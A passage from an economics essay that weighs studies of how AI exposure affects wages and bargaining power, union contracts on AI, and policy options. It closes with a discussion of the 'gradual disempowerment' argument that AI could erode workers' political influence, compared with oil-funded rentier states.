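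Edlich and Slok compared highly exposed occupations with the rest of a sample of 321 from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, real wages in the highly exposed occupations fell behind by about 6.7 percent. They describe this as slower wage growth, but their calculation uses wage levels. The figure therefore means that average pay since 2023 was 6 to 7 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, not that pay grew 6.7 points more slowly every year.

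They detected no effect on employment, but they could easily have missed one, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. The result gives little support to their interpretation that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower wages rather than job cuts. The study also doesn't measure productivity or profits, so it can't show that firms gained anything.

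The gap was largest among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7 percent, and not significant among the highest-paid quarter. It was 24.3 percent for service occupations, but Edlich and Slok advise caution about that figure, which comes from only 239 yearly observations. That is about 22 occupations over eleven years, and only some of them can have been highly exposed.

Edlich and Slok state several other limits. Their exposure score covers only one company's AI, so it probably understates how much AI people use. They could match only 321 of about 800 occupations. The recovery from the pandemic may also have affected pay after 2023.

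The pandemic is probably the most serious of these problems. Restaurants, warehouses and other employers of manual workers raised pay sharply when they ran short of staff. Most of those workers are in the less exposed group, so clerks' pay could have fallen behind theirs even if AI had no effect. This would distort the result most among low-paid occupations, where Edlich and Slok find the largest gap. Their study doesn't make comparisons within industries and firms, as Azar and colleagues do.

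They also estimate that AI costs exposed workers at least $28 billion a year, or roughly $4,800 each. That estimate counts the whole pay gap as money exposed workers would otherwise have had. The loss could be less than $28 billion if part of the gap exists because other people's pay rose unusually fast.

### Where exposed jobs look fine

In February 2026, Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations (*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*). Average weekly wages in the United States had risen by 7.5 percent since the fall of 2022, before adjusting for inflation. They had risen by 8.5 percent in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI and by 16.7 percent in computer systems design. Over the same period, employment had grown by about 2.5 percent nationally but had fallen by 1 percent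 in the most exposed industries and by 5 percent in computer systems design.

Davis then separated occupations by their *experience premium*, the percentage by which experienced workers earn more than beginners. The premium is below 10 percent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and above 100 percent for lawyers and insurance underwriters. Davis treats it as a sign of how much a job depends on knowledge that people can gain only by doing the job, and which AI therefore can't easily copy.

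| Experience premium | Change in yearly wage growth when exposure is higher |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points |
| 90th percentile of occupations | +0.2 points |

Here, "higher" means one standard deviation higher. The effect at the median is too small to distinguish from zero. So the flat average combines losses in jobs that anyone can learn quickly with probable gains in jobs that reward experience. This resembles the pattern Azar and colleagues found by rank, and it fits the idea that workers lose when they become easier to replace.

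The two studies' estimates still differ in size. The 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure are roughly two and a half standard deviations apart. Over three years, Davis's estimate for a typical occupation would add up to a loss of about 0.4 percent, while Azar and colleagues found a 4.9 percent loss in median wages.

Vanguard reported that wages grew faster in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, a more favorable result than Apollo's. Both companies are asset managers, so the industry has no single view of how AI has affected pay.

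SIEPR finds little sign that AI has harmed employment outside the youngest group. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Only 5 percent of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In one study, firms that bought AI for business use expanded their workforce by 10 percent over the next two years. But growing firms may also be the most likely to buy AI, so the purchase may not have caused the growth.

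Stable employment is consistent with the findings of Azar and colleagues, who also found no decline. A large Danish study that SIEPR describes is harder to reconcile with their results. It linked data on workers' AI use with data on their employers, and found that people spent their time differently but their employment, hours and earnings hadn't changed. Unlike the American studies of exposure, it examined whether people used AI. However, like comparisons of firms with and without robots, it could miss a threat that affects both of the groups it compares.

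SIEPR also reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and in hiring that doesn't happen. Both can weaken workers' bargaining power without layoffs, as can the hiring freezes in customer service.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies could come from which workers they compare. Suppose a software firm gives raises of 6 percent to people in jobs exposed to AI and 8 percent to everyone else, while a hotel chain gives 1 percent and 3 percent. The software firm has nine tenths of the exposed jobs and a fifth of the other jobs. Within each firm, exposed workers get raises 2 percentage points smaller than their colleagues do. When the two firms are combined, exposed workers get an average raise of 5.5 percent, compared with 4 percent for everyone else.

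| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise at the software firm | 6% | 8% |
| Raise at the hotel chain | 1% | 3% |
| Average raise | 5.5% | 4% |

Exposed workers get smaller raises than their colleagues at both employers, yet their average raise across the two is larger because most of them work in the industry that is doing well. A study like Davis's would therefore find that exposed jobs had gained, while one like Azar and colleagues' would find that they had lost. The large raises in computer systems design suggest that this partly explains the studies' different results.

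The comparison within firms better isolates AI's effect, because it removes the effect of a booming industry. But workers' bargaining power also depends on how their whole industry is doing. A programmer whose pay rises by 6 percent in a booming industry may still have good offers from elsewhere, even if her colleagues in other jobs got larger raises.

Average pay can also rise because there are fewer low-paid workers. If an office has two juniors on $20 an hour and eight experienced workers on $40, the average is $36. If it stops hiring juniors and those two are promoted or leave, the average rises toward $40, although nobody's rate for the same work has changed. Employers have been hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, so studies of average pay probably make those occupations look better than they are. This affects Davis's data and, to a lesser degree, the government survey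 used by Azar and colleagues and by Edlich and Slok.

The studies also measure exposure differently. Azar and colleagues' main score measures what language models could do, while Edlich and Slok's measures what people have used Claude for. Davis uses an older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that predates ChatGPT. Edlich and Slok report a correlation of only 0.55 between that index and the record of Claude's use, so an occupation can easily be highly exposed in one study and moderately exposed in another. The cutoff matters too, because Edlich and Slok compare a small, extreme group with everyone else, while the other two studies look for a steady change across all levels of exposure.

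Timing explains some of the rest. In the government survey, the wage gap was not yet significant in 2023, and starting pay in the Revelio data fell furthest in 2026. Davis's February article couldn't include the 2026 figures. Measuring from late 2022 also includes a period when few firms had adopted AI.

None of this resolves the conflict with ADP's payroll records, which cover what employers actually paid. Those records show no clear fall in young people's starting salaries, while Azar and colleagues find a fall for junior workers of every age. ADP's figures leave out bonuses, and Revelio's starting pay is partly an estimate, but neither problem explains the gap in advertised pay. Firms could be advertising lower pay and then offering more to the people they most want to hire. To settle this, someone with access to both sources would need to compare pay for the same jobs at the same firms.

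It seems more likely than not that pay for junior office jobs has fallen in relative terms, though perhaps only slightly. The evidence that exposed workers change jobs less often is stronger than the evidence on the size of the pay gap, but it comes from a single study. There is no good evidence yet that exposed workers' pay has fallen in absolute terms.

### The national figures

The same caution applies to the American economy as a whole. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range over the past two years. In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of national income, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*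 (December 2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is lower than the 56 percent that the San Francisco Fed gave for 2018.)

The measured effects of AI on pay are far too small to explain the record low labor share. Even if Edlich and Slok's $28 billion were entirely a transfer from workers to firms, it would be less than 0.1% of a national income of roughly $30 trillion. A wave of so-so automation would produce the current combination of modest productivity growth and a record low labor share, but the labor share was falling long before ChatGPT, and it also drops when profits rise for reasons unrelated to automation.

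Weak productivity growth doesn't show that AI is mediocre either. SIEPR lists reasons why gains might not appear in national statistics yet. AI may speed up only a small part of the economy's work, and tasks it can't do may slow down the rest. Firms also spend time and money reorganizing before they see any benefit, which can lower measured productivity at first. By the Census Bureau's count, only about 20 percent of American firms use AI, although surveys of workers and of larger firms give much higher figures.

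When one occupation's pay falls relative to another's, researchers can at least compare the change with what happened in occupations that AI hardly affects. They can't do the same for the country as a whole, because they can't observe the United States without AI over the same period.

Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, said in Dublin in October 2026 that AI had not yet changed labor market trends, according to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report. Inflation was then about twice the bank's 2 percent target but had not led to large pay increases. Hiring remained low, which gave workers fewer chances to demand raises that would make up for inflation. Lane added that AI's potential to replace certain kinds of worker could also weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce labor's share of income.

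This is a hypothesis from someone whose job is to explain why wages aren't rising, and it doesn't include an estimate of AI's contribution. Low hiring weakens workers' bargaining power whatever the cause. Lane also said AI could raise long-run growth and make up for Europe's shrinking workforce. How much of such a gain would reach workers depends partly on their bargaining power and on institutions, as an analysis published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) points out.

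### How good was the AI?

None of the American studies of pay measured how well AI did the work or how much money it saved. A support agent gets the same exposure score whether a chatbot answers a question for 2 cents or for $2.07, because it can do the task either way. The record of Claude's use counts the tasks people brought to it, but doesn't show what an acceptable result cost, including the checking. So even a solid finding that exposure lowers pay wouldn't show whether mediocre AI was responsible.

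Changes in the pay gap over time don't settle whether mediocre AI is the main danger. If it were, the gap might have narrowed as AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. The gap did narrow in the government survey between 2024 and 2025, but it widened in the Revelio data. Many more firms also adopted AI during those years, which could have widened the gap even if each improvement made AI less harmful.

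A better test would compare occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much it saves, after subtracting the cost of checking and errors. If the so-so argument is right, pay should have fallen more where AI saves little. If AI lowers pay mainly through bargaining, pay should have fallen more where AI saves a lot, because a better chatbot gives the employer a better alternative to the worker.

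## Can unions, law and low unemployment preserve workers' leverage?

Bivens and Zipperer are economists at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the American labor movement. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), they argue that policy choices, rather than technology, are mainly why most workers' pay has grown slowly since 1979. Policymakers, they say, let employers fight off unions, left the federal minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerated high unemployment.

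Their argument starts from employers' power over pay. In a perfectly competitive labor market, only one wage fits a given level of employment, so when pay falls, supply or demand must have changed, and technology is an obvious possible cause. But if changing jobs is costly, as Manning describes, a range of wages is possible, and unions and minimum wages help determine where in that range pay ends up.

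### Was it technology or policy?

In the late 1990s, productivity growth sped up as the internet spread, and most workers got healthy raises because unemployment was low. If new technology were hurting workers, they should have done worst when productivity was growing fastest. Young workers without degrees also got significant raises from 2021 to 2023, when employers were short of staff.

Bivens and Zipperer add that Americans move between occupations less than they used to. About 13 percent of employment shifted between occupations in the 1940s, compared with about 6 percent in the decade after 2000. Other rich countries have had similar technology with different results. Since 2000, the employment rate of people with only a high school education has dropped sharply in the United States but risen in Germany and Britain.

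The differences between countries are hard to explain by technology alone, though they concern jobs rather than pay. The evidence on productivity is weaker, because Bivens and Zipperer measure technology by output per hour, which so-so automation hardly raises. Kiosks and phone menus could displace many workers over a decade while productivity grew slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo found both displacement and slow productivity growth after 1987, and Restrepo found that automation could still explain about half of the fall in industries' labor shares after allowing for the decline of unions. The late 1990s are therefore good evidence that fast technological progress need not hurt workers, but weak evidence about the effects of so-so automation.

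Bivens and Zipperer also argue that a tool's effect depends on who has power over it. Trucking companies use recording devices in cabs to ensure they pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. Drivers could use the same devices to prove how long they wait at ports without pay. The argument is convincing for monitoring tools, but it is harder to see how a support agent could gain leverage over her employer from a chatbot that does her job.

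### AI changes what a union can win

AI shrinks the surplus that a union bargains over. Without AI, a union that raised the claims handler's share of that surplus from 20 to 80 percent would add $30,000 a year to her wage under Nash's rule. If AI could earn the firm $30,000 a year in her place, the union would add only $12,000.

AI also weakens the effect of a boom, as in Leduc and Liu's model. Suppose a worker's share is one half, and a boom raises the value of her work from 100 to 110, her outside option from 50 to 60, and what the firm would earn from AI from 30 to 40.

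| Rise in her wage from | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger union | 30 | 12 |
| A boom | 10 | 5 |

Under the outside option principle, the union would still win her 10 if the firm had AI. Unions and low unemployment therefore help in either case, but they achieve less when the employer has a good alternative.

One advantage of low unemployment over unions is that it helps workers who have no union. Azar and colleagues found that pay has had less effect on quitting since 2022 even in the jobs least exposed to AI. Slower hiring would explain that, and policymakers can influence hiring without knowing anything about AI.

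### A strike against a poor chatbot

AI that replaces strikers only has to keep enough customers from leaving until the strike ends.

Suppose 200 support agents at a shop strike for a raise of $2 an hour. They normally work 40 hours a week at $23 an hour, so the shop pays them $184,000 a week in total. Their answers are worth $240,000 a week to the shop, which leaves it $56,000. During the strike, each agent gets $300 a week from a strike fund. If nobody answers customers, some customers leave for good, which costs the shop $100,000 in future profit for each week of the strike.

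The shop could instead rent a chatbot whose answers are worth half as much as the agents'. Running it and fixing its mistakes costs $40,000 a week, and half as many customers leave.

| Per week of strike | No chatbot | Poor chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Value of answers | $0 | $120,000 |
| Cost of chatbot | $0 | $40,000 |
| Future profit lost | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Shop's result | −$100,000 | +$30,000 |
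| **Shop's loss compared with a normal week** | **$156,000** | **$26,000** |
| **Agents' loss** | **$124,000** | **$124,000** |

The raise would cost the shop $832,000 over a year. A strike would cost it more than that after a little over five weeks without the chatbot, but only after 32 weeks with it. In less than seven weeks, the agents would lose more than the raise would pay them in a year, so they could hope to outlast the shop only if it had no chatbot.

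The shop would never install this chatbot permanently, because the shop earns $56,000 a week with its agents and would earn only $30,000 with the chatbot. Average-quality AI can therefore matter more in a strike than in ordinary business. A much better chatbot would strengthen the shop's position only a little, since this one already removes five sixths of the shop's loss from the strike.

The shop can do this only if the chatbot is ready when the strike begins. If the shop first has to connect new software to its order system, and the engineers who could do that also walk out, the agents may win before the chatbot is working. A chatbot that already drafts the agents' replies on ordinary days is much easier to switch to answering customers on its own, so an assistant that the agents welcome could weaken their next strike.

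Hollywood's actors have already bargained over this risk. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, told members in its *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* that under the 2023 contract a producer would need their consent to use their digital replicas (computer-made copies of real performers) during a strike. The 2026 agreement goes further by forbidding producers to use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A ban protects a strike better than a consent rule because a studio can't get around it by persuading actors one at a time.

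### What unions have won

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules on AI and minimum numbers of writers for shows, according to Rutgers. The contract lets writers use AI as a tool but protects them against fully AI-generated scripts, according to St. Paul Union Advocate's *Poll shows workers trust unions to deliver AI guardrails* (2026). The staffing minimums may protect jobs even where AI is good at writing, because they don't depend on how much work each writer can do.

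The writers' next agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* lists one addition, which requires studios to tell the guild if they license scripts to train commercial AI. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. It had demanded guaranteed payment but didn't get it, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

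The actors' 2023 contract dealt more directly with the incentive to replace people. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*, a studio that uses an actor's replica must pay for the days the actor would have needed to work, at the higher of the actor's usual daily rate and the minimum rate. The studio therefore saves nothing on the actor's pay, though it might still save on sets and scheduling.

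SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, covered in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, has stricter rules for synthetics, AI-generated performers not based on any recognizable actor. Under the 2023 contract, producers had to notify the union and bargain before using one. Now they also state that they don't intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The synthetic must also be better than a replica of a real actor. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can seek damages above what a human actor would have earned.

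The most natural reading of this rule is that it allows brilliant synthetic performers and keeps out mediocre ones. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value," according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. If an arbitrator decided that a smaller budget counts as added value, the rule would also allow so-so automation.

The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, also has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions, its president says in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Workers at the video game company ZeniMax won a requirement that AI support workers rather than replace them, and management must negotiate before introducing new AI tools.

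In early 2025, Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 union members about software that tracks workers or helps manage them for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Thirty-eight percent said their contract had a clause on such software, and 42 percent didn't know whether it did. The most common clause requires employers to notify workers before introducing these tools, and 23 percent reported having one. Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause. That difference remained after controlling for industry and union, but it doesn't prove that preparing to strike won the clause.

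These clauses mostly concern monitoring. If an employer has a chatbot that could do an agent's job, a right to correct the data on her typing speed doesn't help her.

Unions represented 11.2 percent of American workers in 2025, according to Axios, but only 4.4 percent of people in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell most in the information industry, followed by finance, so the workers who may need union protection most seem to be the least likely to have it.

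The law does little to fill this gap. The main American law on layoffs, the WARN Act of 1988, requires advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, but not of hiring freezes or smaller raises. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* recommended the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. The recommendation follows Bivens and Zipperer's view that Congress should strengthen workers' bargaining position and leave the details of AI to each workplace.

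### Do employers keep to these clauses?

In 2024, Politico introduced two AI tools, one that wrote live summaries of political events and one that built reports for subscribers. According to CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union, the journalists' contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools so the union could bargain over them, and to have people oversee the tools' work. In one of the first major American rulings of this kind, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken both rules. The company then shut down both tools.

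The arbitrator also judged the quality of the work, finding that AI was faster but couldn't yet match the newsroom's standards of accuracy and accountability, according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. A better tool would have made the argument about quality harder to win, but Politico would still have had to give notice and bargain.

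The case shows that a union can enforce such a clause, but slowly. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 and won in November 2025, according to *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*. If a shop used a chatbot in a strike despite a clause against it, the strike could end more than a year before an arbitrator ruled, unless a court stepped in sooner. The clause would deter the shop only if the damages exceeded what it gained by winning the strike.

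Most accounts of the Politico case come from the winning side, and a few prominent victories can't show how often employers break such clauses without consequences. Some violations probably go unnoticed, since a member who doesn't know whether her contract has such a clause is unlikely to report a breach.

### When strong unions attract machines

Suppose AI could do the claims handler's work at a full cost of 80. If her wage is 75, her employer has no reason to buy it. If her union raises the wage to 90 and the contract doesn't limit automation, the firm will replace her. She gains 15 a year until the AI arrives, and then she has to take the job that pays 50.

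In *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023), Presidente found evidence of this incentive across countries. Firms invested more in industrial robots where labor institutions favored workers. The link was stronger in industries where firms must sink a lot of money into plants and equipment. A carmaker can't easily move a factory once it's built, so workers there can demand more. Robots reduce the number of people who can make that demand. An insurer's office ties up less money, so this motive may be weaker for AI in offices.

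Minimum wages can have a similar effect. *People versus machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) found that when American minimum wages rose between 1980 and 2015, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of the jobs that machines could do. Azar and colleagues' model predicts the opposite where employers have been holding pay down, so the effect probably varies by place.

Neither study shows that unions leave workers worse off, and strongly unionized countries differ from others in ways that also affect robot use, such as their mix of industries. Byambasuren's German results even suggest that unions protect workers from the threat of robots. But the evidence suggests that a union takes a risk if it bargains over pay alone. The actors' rule on replicas avoids this risk because raising an actor's daily rate also raises the price of using the replica. A support agents' union could ask for something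 similar, such as a payment to displaced agents for every task the shop automates.

### Can policy make AI more useful to workers?

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want to change which AI tools companies build. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

Two hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance could both keep planes flying but would affect mechanics' leverage differently. One guides untrained people through each repair, so airlines no longer need trained mechanics and can easily replace them. The other makes mechanics' training more valuable by suggesting tests to them, handling their paperwork and generating practice cases.

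Acemoglu and colleagues divide new technologies into five kinds: those that make labor more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, reduce the expertise a task requires, or create new tasks. Only the last kind is unambiguously pro-worker. An AI assistant that makes a novice nearly as good as a veteran may therefore not count as pro-worker, even though it raises the novice's pay.

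They give three reasons companies build too few pro-worker tools. Firms and developers expect to earn more from automating expertise than from making it more valuable. Past choices about technology also steer later ones, an effect called path dependence. And many AI researchers share an ideology whose highest goal is machines that surpass all human abilities.

The paper considers nine policies:

- investing in pro-worker AI for health care and education
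- building AI expertise in government
- funding worthwhile AI projects through grants
- running competitions that reward excellent tools
- changing a tax code that favors some investments over others
- strengthening competition between companies
- giving workers a voice in how firms use AI
- discouraging firms from taking workers' expertise without permission
- loosening licensing rules

The tax proposal has the clearest connection to so-so automation. Suppose an employer pays an 8 percent tax on the claims handler's wage of 75, bringing her cost to 81, but pays no such tax on software. It would replace her with an AI system that costs 80, whereas without the tax it would have kept her. Removing the difference in tax would prevent only automation that saves very little, and the employer would still buy a much cheaper system.

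Loosening licensing rules could work against the paper's aim in some jobs. It would let nurses or technicians use AI to do work that only doctors may do now, but it would also reduce the extra income doctors earn because licensing limits competition.

Acemoglu and colleagues are optimistic partly because they think AI is better suited to helping experts than to replacing them. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless almost all the time, while a tool that an expert supervises can be useful despite its mistakes. Automation does have to be that reliable in surgery, but a shop can profit from a chatbot that makes many mistakes if its customers suffer most of the consequences. A chatbot used to break a strike can perform even worse and still serve its purpose. AI has also become more reliable, which makes it better at both assisting experts and replacing them.

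### What does it cost to hold back automation?

American farming is the best argument against protecting jobs from machines. If farm workers in 1800 had won contracts that kept machines out of the fields, most Americans might still be farming, for a small fraction of today's income. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that automation isn't bad in itself and point out that it has made services that once required an expert cheap and widely available.

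The cost of a clause that keeps the claims handler in her job is easy to see when AI is very good. Suppose AI could do her work for 5 a year, and she could produce 50 in another job. The clause would cost society 45 a year to protect the 25 she earns above her outside option. The firm would save 70 a year by replacing her, so it could pay her that 25 every year and still keep 45.

That objection is much weaker when AI saves little. In the competitive model with a fixed number of machines, blocking so-so automation reduces output slightly and prevents a much larger fall in wages. If firms can get all the machines they want, though, blocking it deprives workers of a tiny gain. Where workers earn rents, a clause that blocks it can even make society richer, as with the AI system that would do the handler's work for 70.

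Unions and governments have to set terms before anyone knows how good the AI will be. The Hollywood agreements run until 2030, while the best AI's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between late 2025 and July 2026. A flat ban that keeps out so-so AI in the first year of a contract could keep out very good AI by the fourth. A requirement to give notice and bargain again adapts better, because the two sides can look at what the new system saves and decide how to share it. The requirement also gives the employer a reason to wait for AI that saves enough to pay for the workers' agreement.

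## Does weaker leverage at work become weaker political power?

Labor laws, minimum wages and taxes on automation all depend on a government that has some reason to care what workers want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove much of that reason. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as institutions stop needing people to take part. It can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power.

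Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. When machines can do the work and the thinking, institutions need people less, and voters and customers lose influence too.
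4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people. AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses spread from one institution to another. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example, and the new laws can make it richer.
6. If people lose influence everywhere at once, they may become unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps for good.

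This argument rests mostly on the claim that being needed protects people even when they do nothing to protect themselves. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, whoever wins the election. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered if their share of wealth and influence shrinks, even if they live better than ever. They are absolutely disempowered if they can no longer get what they need, for example because data center operators outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to win it back. A country where workers have little say this year may still recover.

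### How good does the AI have to be?

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because machines become more competitive in almost all of society's functions. Machines can compete by being better than people or by being cheaper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress, and interprets Kulveit and colleagues' argument as requiring AI that is more capable than human experts in many connected fields. If being cheaper is enough, average-quality AI might also reduce people's influence.

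For an employer like the support agent's shop, it often is enough, so leverage at work can weaken long before AI reaches expert level.

Governments may be able to use even worse AI than companies can. Suppose a benefits office lets a chatbot decide claims, and it gets one in ten wrong. The office saves on salaries, while an applicant who is wrongly refused bears most of the harm and can't take her claim to a rival office. Only appeals, courts and elections give the office a reason to care about these mistakes. Similarly, a government that doesn't mind questioning innocent people would still find a surveillance program useful if half the people it flagged were innocent.

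Rulers also need people to use force on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own population. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace people with AI because it is faster and potentially cheaper. It also asks whether such systems could leave room for the kind of human disobedience that has helped prevent nuclear war. Machines that only have to break up a protest by unarmed people could be much less capable than the very good AI an army needs to fight another modern army.

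Average-quality AI can be enough to replace people in one function, but it is much less likely to be enough in almost all functions. In mid-2026, AI still failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. An institution that replaces most of its people still needs the rest, and those who remain may have more leverage than before.

### If people still do one indispensable task

People who do bottleneck tasks can earn more as AI improves, but that doesn't mean their leverage protects everybody else.

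Suppose AI does nearly all the work in a country of 100 million adults, but only 20,000 human engineers can repair the power grid. The engineers can stop the whole economy by walking out, so they can demand high pay and probably some political influence. The other 99.98 million adults could all go on strike and hardly reduce output. The government has a strong reason to keep the engineers happy, but their importance gives it no reason to do anything for the others.

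Now suppose the repairs are easy to learn and 20 million people could do them. The economy still needs human workers, but no particular one, so each engineer has little leverage. A strike threat would work only if millions of potential replacements also refused to work. A large group therefore has to organize before it can bargain, while a small group of experts can bargain almost as soon as it is needed.

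The engineers could use their power for everyone's benefit, perhaps by striking for a public pension. But they might prefer a large raise for themselves. Their high pay would also give the government a strong reason to train more engineers or automate the repairs.

People therefore keep some leverage while a bottleneck task requires them, but there may be only 20,000 such people. A whole population has leverage only if an economy or an army needs work that a large part of the population does.

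### Can the winners compensate the losers?

So-so automation creates little new wealth to share with the people it harms. Very capable AI creates more wealth, but it also makes governments less dependent on workers.

Suppose AI takes over the job of the insurance claims handler, who produces work worth $100,000 a year, earns $75,000 and could earn $50,000 elsewhere. She moves to the $50,000 job. The government taxes wages and profits at 20 percent. For simplicity, assume the AI supplier is abroad and pays no tax in her country.

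| | No AI | AI costs 70 | AI costs 40 | AI costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her wage | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Firm's profit | 25 | 30 | 60 | 95 |
| Tax revenue | 20 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| Part of the revenue that comes from her wage | 75% | 63% | 45% | 34% |

If AI costs 70, the firm's entire gain covers only a fifth of her loss, and the government has less money than before. But the government still depends mainly on her taxes, so it has a reason to care whether she finds good work.

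If AI costs 5, the firm could easily compensate the handler for her loss. But two thirds of the tax revenue now comes from the firm, so a government that wants more revenue would gain more by pleasing the firm than by retraining her.

A political bargain looks easiest in between. When AI costs 40, the firm can afford to compensate her, and her wage still supplies nearly half of the revenue. How long this period lasts depends on how quickly the price of AI falls.

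### What oil states suggest

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future economy run by AI with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from natural resources. A government that sells oil doesn't need most of its citizens' work. It can tax them lightly, use some of the oil money to buy their support, and use the rest to stay in power.

Political scientists disagree about how well this describes real oil states. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But comparing oil states with other countries can be misleading. A dictatorship may depend on oil because bad government kept other industries from developing, in which case oil didn't cause the dictatorship.

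To deal with this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratize more slowly, as it comes to depend more on oil, but they found no such tendency.

Andersen and Ross replied that this might be right for the years before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the income from oil in developing countries until governments captured it in the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil hinders democracy when the government gets the money, as the theory of rentier states predicts.

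This matters for AI because many countries will rent it from foreign companies. Their governments would be more like those of oil states before the 1970s. They would lose some wage tax revenue and gain little from AI, so they would be short of money but still depend on their workers. The closest parallel to a modern oil state would be a country that is home to very profitable AI companies and taxes them heavily.

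So-so AI can't support a rentier state. Oil from a good well sells for far more than it costs to pump, and a rentier state funds itself from the difference. A chatbot that cuts the cost of an answer from $2.30 to $2.07 leaves only 23 cents to tax.

Norway complicates the comparison further, because it has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. The usual explanation is that it had strong institutions before it found oil. Simon Lermen, commenting on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that applies the idea to AI, doubts this because Norway and the Congo, a common pair of examples, differ in too many other ways to show that institutions kept Norway democratic. Whatever the explanation, Norway shows that a government can earn a great deal from oil without turning against its voters.

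(There is also an economic version of the resource curse, in which oil and gas crowd out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support it. That argument is about industry rather than political power.)

The best evidence shows that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, not that it destroys established democracies. By analogy, AI revenue would be more likely to keep an authoritarian government in power than to end elections in a country that has held them for a century. But oil states still need human police, soldiers and clerks. A government that could also replace them with AI would depend on its people less than any oil state has, so the comparison might understate the danger.

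### The threat of revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson offer a different account of where political power comes from. They argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the franchise, or right to vote, to poorer people because they feared a revolution.

The elites could have promised to share their wealth instead, but nobody had much reason to believe them. Crowds are dangerous only at certain times, such as during a recession or after a lost war, and the elites could stop sharing once the danger had passed. Giving poorer people the vote was more credible because it let them set future taxes.

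Suppose, using invented numbers, that a revolution would gain the poor an average of 30 a year after subtracting what it destroys. The elite can give them at most 60 in any year, and gives them anything only in years when a revolution is possible.

- If a revolution is possible in one year out of five, the handouts average at most 12 a year. That isn't enough to prevent a revolution, so the elite has to offer the vote.
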